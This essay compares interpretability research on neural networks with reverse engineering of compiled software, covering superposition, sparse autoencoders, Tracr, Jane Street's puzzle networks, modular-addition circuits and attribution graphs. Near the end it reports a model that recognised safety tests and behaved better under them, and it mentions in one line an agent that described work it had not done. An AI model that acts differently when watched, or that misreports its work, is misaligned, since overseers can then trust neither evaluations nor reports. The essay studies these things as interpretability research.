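A readable copy can still suggest what to look for in the original. Blanchard found that encoding detectors from Google and a Mozilla developer take the same general approach as his. They rule out encodings in which the bytes would be invalid, then use statistics to choose among the rest. Chughtai and colleagues similarly found that small networks learned the same general algorithm but differed in the details. Researchers with a readable copy of a network could treat the copy's method as a hypothesis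 about the original and test it with activation patching.

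## Where do weights differ from binaries?

An analyst of an unfamiliar binary can rely on the processor's manual, compiler conventions, and the fact that somebody wrote the program for a purpose. Researchers know a network's architecture just as precisely, but they have no documentation of what its activations mean, and nobody chose its weights. However, they have some tools that software analysts lack.

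### Which directions act as variables?

Each register in a processor holds one number at a time. A researcher who knows every operation in a network still doesn't know which directions in its activations act as variables. Suppose one part of a network produces activations h, and the next part multiplies them by a matrix of weights W. Choose any matrix M that has an inverse, change the earlier weights so that they produce Mh, and replace W with WM⁻¹. The network behaves as before, because

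(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* to explain why the individual numbers in a word embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) need not mean anything. A compiler has a little of the same freedom, since it could swap rcx and rdx throughout the stock function. But a 64-bit Intel processor has only 16 general-purpose registers, and compilers don't spread one variable across all of them.

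Some layers narrow the choice by encouraging features to line up with neurons, but superposition often prevents this.

A toy network can fit up to five rare features into two dimensions. In Elhage and colleagues' version, when each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, in opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

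The five features, A to E, each have a direction of length 1, 72 degrees from the next. If only B is present, reading its neighbour A with a dot product gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, instead of 0. The next layer can filter out this interference by subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B present, reading | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
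| Only B present, after the filter | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and E present, reading | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| B and E present, after the filter | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter works when B is alone. When B and E occur together, the two activations are (0.62, 0), the same as for A alone at a strength of 0.62. The filtered readings then miss both features that are present and show one that is absent. If each feature occurs on a tenth of inputs, independently of the others, B and E coincide on one input in a hundred, so the network gains more from storing five features than it loses from such errors. A program can also pack several values into one register, but each value has its own bits, so reading one never picks up part of another.

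Researchers can also miss a feature that the network can use well if their test reads it too simply. In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), two features share a single activation, h = f₁ − f₂. If each feature occurs 1% of the time, reading the first as max(0, h) captures 99% of its variation. The best reading that only multiplies h by a number and adds a constant captures 50%, however rare the features are.

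Overlap between features can also carry information. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a network in which the features for rock, paper and scissors overlap with each other but not with those for heads and tails, because of how the objects in each game are related. An analyst who treated all overlap as interference would lose that information.

### Are features the right units?

Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also assumes that a definite list of such properties exists. In its strongest form, the assumption is that everything a network computes consists of features that people can understand individually. If so, researchers could list all the features and check them for anything dangerous.

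Ordinary programs give some reason for doubt. In the stock function, rcx holds the address where the list ends. This address doesn't describe the shop or its stock, and only someone who understands the loop can make sense of it. A network may have similar internal values, which researchers would struggle to name if they looked only at the inputs that activate them.

A program's behavior can also depend on facts that it doesn't store in any variable. A chess program that compares millions of continuations may reject a move because the move loses the queen five turns later, even though no variable means "this loses the queen". Similarly, a network might pursue a goal without having a feature for it, and a complete list of its features would not reveal the goal.

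Some features may also need more than one direction. Several language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In experiments that Shi and colleagues review, patching only the circle had most of the effect of patching the whole layer. But they also describe a rival explanation for such circles, in which twelve overlapping one-dimensional features produce a similar shape for the months.

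Training can also lead feature-finding tools to learn the wrong features. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and "dog" occurs only when "animal" does. A sparse autoencoder that learns both directions needs a total strength of 2 to describe a dog. It can lower this to 1 by changing its "dog" direction to the sum of the two and not activating "animal" when a dog is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty on total strength is smaller. A researcher who looked at the inputs that most activate the "animal" feature would see only animals and might never notice that none of them were dogs.

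Shi and colleagues report a real case of this in Google's Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words that begin with S did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word had taken over its role.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked more directly for a unique list of features. They trained a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary and found that many features break down into combinations of others. Shi and colleagues report that for one GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 directions, a second dictionary of 2,304 explained about 55% of the variation.

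Defenders of features have good replies to much of this. An analyst can name rcx after understanding the loop, and researchers could likewise name a puzzling feature after working out the circuit around it. A circle still lies in a plane, so the basic unit could be a small group of directions. The problem with "animal" and "dog" arises even without superposition, so it is evidence against sparse autoencoders rather than against features. Leask and colleagues themselves think sparse autoencoders may still be useful.

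These replies support treating features as working units, much like the record types an analyst defines while reading decompiled code. They don't justify the plan of listing every feature and declaring a network safe, because that plan requires a complete list, with nothing important outside it.

### No source code to check against

Won and colleagues could score language models on restoring names and types because they had compiled the test programs themselves and kept the source code. A network's weights come from training, so there is no source code to check an explanation against. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, notes that interpretability has no accepted measure of whether an explanation is complete or matches what the network does.

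Researchers therefore use indirect measures, which can mislead. In one common test, a language model describes a feature in words and then predicts from the description when the feature will be active. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which sparse autoencoders with random directions, but otherwise trained normally, scored 0.87 on this test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The random directions were much worse for controlling a known circuit in GPT-2, so some tests can distinguish the two.

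Another experiment from the same survey tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two popular kinds reconstructed about 67% of the variation but found only three of the directions, while a third kind found 99.9% of them. This check requires knowing the true features, so nobody can run it on a language model, whose true features are unknown.

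Like interpretability researchers, malware analysts have no source code. Langner never saw the source code of Stuxnet, but he tested his explanation against the layout of the plant at Natanz. Interpretability researchers can also test predictions, for example about what will happen when they change a weight. But Langner had two advantages over them. His tools came from a field that had always been able to compile a program and compare the decompiler's output with the original. He could also assume that the code made sense to the people who wrote it, which rules out many explanations that would fit the same behaviour.

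### Why a rough explanation can look adequate

In the stock function, the instruction `jne skip` begins with the hexadecimal byte 75. Changing one bit of that byte makes it 74, which turns the instruction into `je skip`, and the function then adds up the sold items instead of the unsold ones. An analyst who misreads that instruction will usually find out as soon as they compare a prediction with a real run.

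Networks tolerate small changes much better than binaries do. Developers routinely round weights from 16 bits to 8 or even 4 to save memory. This changes nearly every weight slightly, yet the model usually performs almost as well. An explanation of a network can therefore get many details wrong and still predict most outputs. It can also miss important behavior, since an explanation that leaves out a failure on one input in 10,000 is still right 99.99% of the time.

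Binaries, like networks, can hide rare behaviour, but the condition that triggers it usually appears in the disassembly as an instruction the analyst has not yet explained. Some unexplained activity is normal in a network, so it doesn't stand out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that circuits may capture only part of a model's computation and that it is hard to check whether they are sufficient.

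If features are the right units, this difference shrinks. Only a small share of the features in a dictionary are active on any one input, and a researcher could ignore the rest, just as an analyst ignores code that didn't run. This works only as well as the dictionary does, since whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct may also affect the output. The tolerance is useful when a rough explanation is enough, such as why a classifier confuses two kinds of fish.

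### What researchers can do with a network

Full access to activations and repeatable runs give interpretability researchers an advantage mainly over neuroscientists, since a debugger gives reverse engineers much the same access to an ordinary program.

Gradients have no real counterpart in most software. In a neural network, one forward pass and one backward pass give the rate at which a chosen output would change with each weight and activation for a given input. To find the rates for the weights by trial, a researcher would have to change them one at a time, which would take a billion runs for a network with a billion weights. In many programs, including the `check` function, the gradient would be zero nearly everywhere.

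However, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If a neuron computes max(0, x − 5) and x is 3, the gradient is zero, although raising x to 8 would raise the neuron's output from 0 to 3. A researcher who relied on the gradient would conclude that x didn't matter.

These differences all occur together in trained networks, so it is hard to tell from those networks alone which ones cause the most trouble. Experiments on systems that people designed can separate the differences.

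| System | Where its design came from | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| A microprocessor | Engineers | The methods of analysis |
| A transformer compiled from a program | A short program | The format of weights |
| The same transformer after compression | A program, then training | The effect of training |
| A network that computes a hash | A puzzle designer | The format of weights, without an answer key |

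### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand the chip's design completely. Enthusiasts had worked out from microscope photographs how its 3,510 transistors connect, so a simulator could show the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, to test whether the methods would lead to the textbook account, in which some circuits fetch and decode instructions, registers hold numbers and an arithmetic unit adds them.

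They first disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the others stopped one or two of the games. Each of these does only a small job, such as helping to add two bits, that one game happened to need while starting, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

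They then looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Several responded strongly, but none had a direct role in setting the brightness. They also tested whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another. This test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but in Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers.

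Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the chip's transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them explains little about how the chip carries out an instruction.

These failures came from the methods, not from missing data, because the simulation recorded everything and the chip behaves the same way every time. This matters for interpretability because researchers there also remove neurons, look for inputs that activate particular neurons, and reduce activations to a smaller set of signals.

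Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from the result. First, Jonas and Kording point out that starting a whole game uses many functions at once, and that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can isolate one operation more easily, for example by comparing "The key near the cabinet" with "The keys near the cabinet". Second, the three games were different programs running on the same chip. Olah compares the processor to a network's architecture, which interpretability researchers already know.

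### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language with two main kinds of operation. The compiler turns operations that change each item in a sequence separately into layers of neurons. It turns operations that average values from selected positions into attention heads, which move information between positions. To do this, it works out which values each variable can take, gives every variable its own dimensions, arranges the operations into layers and writes out the weights.

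One of the programs calculates the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a layer of neurons writes 1 for each x and 0 for any other letter, and an attention head then averages these numbers over the positions up to the current one. Of the network's 14 dimensions, twelve represent the input, one holds the ones and zeros, and one holds the answer. Someone with a list of what each dimension means can follow the whole calculation.

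Weights can therefore be readable. The networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote for simple video games also support this conclusion. But compiled networks have no superposition and are not trained.

Lindner and colleagues then froze the compiled weights and trained only one matrix, which squeezed the 14 dimensions into fewer. They trained it to make the smaller network match the original's output and its activations at every layer. Six dimensions were enough to do the task about as well. With eight, the matrix mostly gave separate dimensions to the variables that the calculation needs, dropped those that identify other letters, and let the rarely active variables for position overlap.

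A program that sorts numbers gave a more worrying result. For each number, the program counts how many are no larger, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and then moves it there. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its activations and those of the original compiled network was only about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible place, so the third of five would be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), while the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number, such as 3.

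A researcher who treated the original program as ground truth would have described this variable wrongly, and the network's accuracy would not have revealed the mistake. The training was quite restrictive, since it changed one matrix and explicitly rewarded similar activations. Ordinary training leaves a network far freer to depart from any method a person would have in mind.

Other researchers have since used Tracr to test a tool that finds circuits automatically. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar". A method that fails on a compiled network is unlikely to work on a trained one, but success is little evidence that the method can handle superposition or variables that nobody planned.

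### Jane Street's hash puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street published a network with all its weights and asked people to work out what it did. The network output 0 for almost every input. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), one solver's account, reports 2,721 layers and 55 inputs. Jane Street's own account describes the work of another solver, a university student called Alex.

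Alex saw at once that nobody had trained the network, because all the weights were whole numbers. He started with the last two layers. For each of 16 bytes v, they compute

max(0, v − x − 1) − 2 max(0, v − x) + max(0, v − x + 1),

where x is a fixed number. For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if every byte matches. Alex could now read the 16 target bytes from the weights, but he didn't know how the rest of the network produced the bytes to compare with them.

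He spent hours tracing smaller parts without success, then tried to solve the whole network as a set of equations, but the solver never finished. He merged neurons that only passed a value along or duplicated another neuron, which cut the number of neurons from about two million to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Next he worked out the range of values each neuron could take and switched to a solver for true-or-false problems. After a day it had cut 200,000 variables to 20,000, and then it stopped making progress.

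After many days, Alex asked himself what a puzzle designer would have chosen. Every attempt to work backwards from the network's output had failed, which suggested a cryptographic hash. Its layer widths also repeated 32 times, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions work in 32 blocks. He ran some text through the network and several hash functions, and MD5 matched.

Alex then noticed that the network gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. In two days he matched the network's neurons to the variables of MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the input's length incorrectly. Jane Street told him the error was accidental. The answer was two English words with a space between them. Alex had tried to guess it before, but his list of 10,000 common words was too short, and he solved the puzzle with a longer one.

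Jane Street doesn't give a total time. Solving took one day and the error took two, and the work before he thought of a hash took "many days". His roommate had given up after two nights.

A person can match thousands of layers of weights to a known algorithm, and even find a mistake the designer missed. Alex could do this quickly once he had guessed the algorithm, much as reverse engineers recognise a familiar cipher in malware. He had no gradients to use, because Jane Street had built the network from logic gates that don't provide them. But every neuron had a definite job, and he could ask what a person would have wanted the network to do. Understanding the network didn't give him the answer, because MD5 is hard to reverse even for someone who knows exactly how it works.

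For its next puzzle, Jane Street shuffled the layers of a trained network and asked people to put the 97 weight matrices back in order, with 10,000 data points to help. *I Dropped a Neural Net*, by the first person to solve it, describes the puzzle. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) presents a method, developed with extensive use of Claude Code, that takes three and a half minutes on a cheap desktop computer. Solvers didn't have to explain what the network had learned.

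The Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, has published two small transformers as puzzles. Both were trained until they made no mistakes, and solvers must explain the algorithm each one learned. The larger transformer has only two attention layers, while the hash network has more than 2,700 layers. But nobody chose the transformer's algorithm, so a solver can't ask, as Alex did, what a designer would have picked.

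## How much of a trained network has been reverse engineered?

Researchers can judge an explanation of a trained network as they would a decompiled game, by how much of the original it covers, how well it reproduces the original's behaviour, and how much work it took. They have almost completely explained small networks that do arithmetic, although they still disagree about a central step. In language models, they have explained some behaviours on some inputs.

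### Addition on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of a whole trained network. The network is a one-layer transformer, with 512 neurons and roughly 225,000 weights, that adds on the 113-hour clock described earlier. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, it answered nearly all the others correctly.

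For each of several whole numbers k, the network does the following with the inputs a and b:

1. It represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, and does the same for b. This places both numbers on a circle.
2. It works out the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.

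It then adds up the scores for the different values of k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main network.

On this 113-hour clock, 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. With k = 14, each hour is 14/113 of a turn, so 50 lies at 700/113 turns, or 22/113 after dropping six whole turns. Similarly, 80 lies at 103/113. Adding the two positions gives 125/113, or 12/113 after dropping a whole turn. The number 17 also lies at 12/113, so it gets the top score. But 25 is next to it, at 11/113, and scores 0.998. The other values of k distinguish 17 from 25. The table gives the scores if all five values of k count equally.

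| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values from simple formulas. The network's error rose by only 3%, and its accuracy didn't change. When they kept only the five frequencies in the output scores, the error fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five raised it sharply.

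The formula in step 3 accounts for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Anyone can check it on all 12,769 inputs, an exhaustive test that is impossible for a language model. The researchers describe the manual effort as significant and doubt that the approach would scale without automation.

### The step that is still in dispute

Within months, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that a very similar network used a different method. This network had constant attention, so it could not use attention to multiply the cosines and sines in step 2. Instead, it averaged the two points on the circle. The paper calls this method the Pizza and the one above the Clock.

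Averaging has a weakness. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. On their 59-hour clock, the score therefore shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle:

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network to one circle, this formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network's accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another.

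Neither explanation covered how the neurons carried out their part of the calculation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that earlier researchers had run that layer on every input and recorded the results. This is like listing a function's outputs instead of reading its code. Yip and colleagues worked out the missing step for Pizza networks. Each neuron supplies the area of one narrow rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59). This allowed them to use the layer's weights to put a limit on its error, without trying every input.

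*On the geometry and topology of representations* then challenged the distinction between the two methods. It examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, the activations of the first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc, which only the Pizza method predicts. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. If so, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified what the network computes but not how it computes it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) offers another account, in which both kinds of network follow the same, more abstract algorithm.

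Even so, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) calls modular addition fully reverse-engineered. It studies networks that do modular multiplication, which had looked much messier because researchers had analysed them with waves suited to addition. On a 7-hour clock, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. The paper relabelled the numbers by their exponents and found the same kind of tidy circles as for addition. Similarly, a disassembler set to the wrong processor turns good code into nonsense. A failure to find structure in a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

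### One behaviour in GPT-2

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues published the best-known early circuit in a language model, GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to suppress "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, some of them backups that take over when an experiment disables others. On its own, the circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for the right name.

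This explains one behaviour on one sentence pattern. It doesn't cover what the same heads do with other text, and it may not hold for another copy of the model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design, all at least 98.9% accurate on this task. It measured how few heads can carry the information that decides the answer, which is a narrower question than Wang and colleagues'. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and each of the other models needed two. The five shared a training recipe, so the difference from GPT-2 may come from the recipe rather than from chance. But the paper also examined 30 small networks trained to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All were perfectly accurate, yet the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

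### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues treated each attention head as a unit, although a head can do many unrelated jobs. Anthropic's attribution graphs use features instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which works roughly like this:

1. Train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what those layers will output instead of rewriting one set of activations. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
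2. Run the model on one prompt. Keep the attention patterns from that run fixed, and add a correction wherever the substitute's output is wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight that connects them. The results form a graph from the prompt to the output.
4. Remove the parts that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the behaviour explained.
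5. Group and label what remains, often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the results, describes asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step and had not just memorised the answer.

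The graphs leave a lot unexplained. Without the corrections, the best substitute for a smaller test model chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly, but only because the method forces them to. A decompiler could reproduce any program by pasting in the original machine code wherever it failed, so this match does not validate the graphs the way a matching checksum validates a decompilation. The graphs also show what information the model moved from one word to another, but not why attention moved it.

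Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. If the unsuccessful attempts took as long as the successful ones, each satisfying explanation required roughly one or two working days, and it explained a single run, much like a trace of a program. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read connections that hold for every prompt, which would be closer to reading code. This worked for adding small numbers, but interference between features often made the connections hard to interpret.

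Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for other companies' models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications by researchers from five organisations. Outsiders can therefore check the method, but they can't run it on Claude.

| Case | Coverage | Match with behaviour | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario 64 | Every instruction | Identical bytes | About two years, by volunteers |
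| Modular addition | Most of a one-layer network | 95% of the variation in output scores | Significant manual effort |
| Indirect objects in GPT-2 small | 26 of 144 heads, for one sentence pattern | 87% of the preference for the right name | Unclear |
| Attribution graphs | Part of one run at a time | 50% of next tokens without corrections, in a small test model | A few hours per prompt |

### Making networks easier to read

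Developers can also train networks to be easier to understand. In November 2025 OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. One circuit predicts whether a string in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the string. On a set of simple tasks, the sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability.

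However, a weight-sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one with the same ability, and OpenAI had trouble keeping such networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The method also mostly helps with new networks, so it is more like asking programmers to write clearer code than like reverse engineering an existing program.

Parameter decomposition works on existing networks by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces, each a pair of directions like those in the low-rank approximation of a fine-tuning change. The pieces are trained so that, on any one input, most of them can be removed without changing the output. The few that remain are candidates for the mechanism at work, though someone still has to work out what each piece does. Because the pieces add up to the original weights, any unexplained part of the weights remains in pieces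 nobody has understood, whereas a sparse autoencoder can leave out part of the activations. Researchers developed the method on toy networks, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies it to a language model.

AI agents could do much of this labour. Language models have already translated the Breakout network into accurate Python programs, but GPT-6 Astra had written that network's weights to follow a plan. Agents' explanations would also need checking, since the agent Quarkslab tested sometimes described work it hadn't done.

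### When several explanations fit

A thorough check can also leave more than one possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ. The network was small enough that they could try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for logic gates that the neurons in each circuit could represent, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

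For example, suppose a neuron's activation is about 0 if both inputs are 0, about 1 if one of them is 1, and about 2 if both are. If a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron is an OR gate. If only values above 1.5 count, it is an AND gate. The neurons in the next layer rule out some of these choices, but many combinations remain.

Starting from a candidate algorithm did not single out one explanation of the network. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues tested both algorithms with interventions similar to activation patching, and both matched the network perfectly. They found 159 ways in total to match an algorithm to the neurons.

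Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that richer behaviour rules out some explanations. XOR has only four basic inputs, so it rules out very few explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments, so preferring the smallest circuit would not solve the problem, even where researchers could find it.

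Decompilation has a milder form of the same problem. Analysts of the stock function may disagree about names and types, but the processor's manual defines what each instruction does. A network's weights also determine its arithmetic, but they don't determine which activations count as "true", and so whether a neuron is an OR gate or an AND gate. The stock function also had one original source file, even if analysts can't identify it from the binary, whereas for a trained network there may be no fact about which interpretation is right.

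Méloux and colleagues suggest that having more than one explanation of a network may not matter if the explanations only have to help people predict or control it. Two explanations that agree on every input predict the network equally well. But explanations that seem to agree may do so only on the inputs researchers have tried, or they may imply different changes when someone wants to remove a behaviour.

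### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field should plan as if mechanistic interpretability will not work out. He compares networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. He also doubts that anyone can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. An explanation that short would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

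Hendrycks's third argument is the field's record. In 2023, for example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the circuit worked less well when they slightly changed the format of the task. He would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control models directly, as steering does.

The argument about length is weaker than it seems. An operating system's source code doesn't fit into a paragraph either, but programmers manage by looking up the part they need. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because an explanation of a network can omit them and still predict nearly every output. As for the track record, the article's list of disappointments leaves out attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published two months earlier. Those graphs are better evidence than most of the items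 on the list, but a success rate of one prompt in four does not refute him.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced that it had shifted from complete reverse engineering to practical problems. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations. The team now thought it would have learned more by testing them on useful tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but this mostly turned out to be false.

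The team's example of useful work was an experiment at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time in safety tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that was linked to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to understand the rest of the model to find this.

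Some researchers objected that major discoveries tend to come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted their uses. Yip and colleagues had already given a more specific reason for ambitious work. If an explanation treats a layer of neurons as a black box, the layer could do something the explanation doesn't predict, so the explanation can't support guarantees about the worst case. DeepMind's team accepted that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and did not call for an end to it.

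Binary analysts rarely try to recover a whole program either, so DeepMind's new approach is close to normal practice in reverse engineering. But, as Magin objected, analysts can read selectively only because of their tools. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are attempts to build comparable tools for networks, and better versions would help a team that wants to study only the relevant part of a model. The Sonnet experiment shows that researchers can answer some questions without such tools, but it also shows the limits of doing so. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate of misbehaviour could have been higher than 8%, and the researchers could not tell how much higher.
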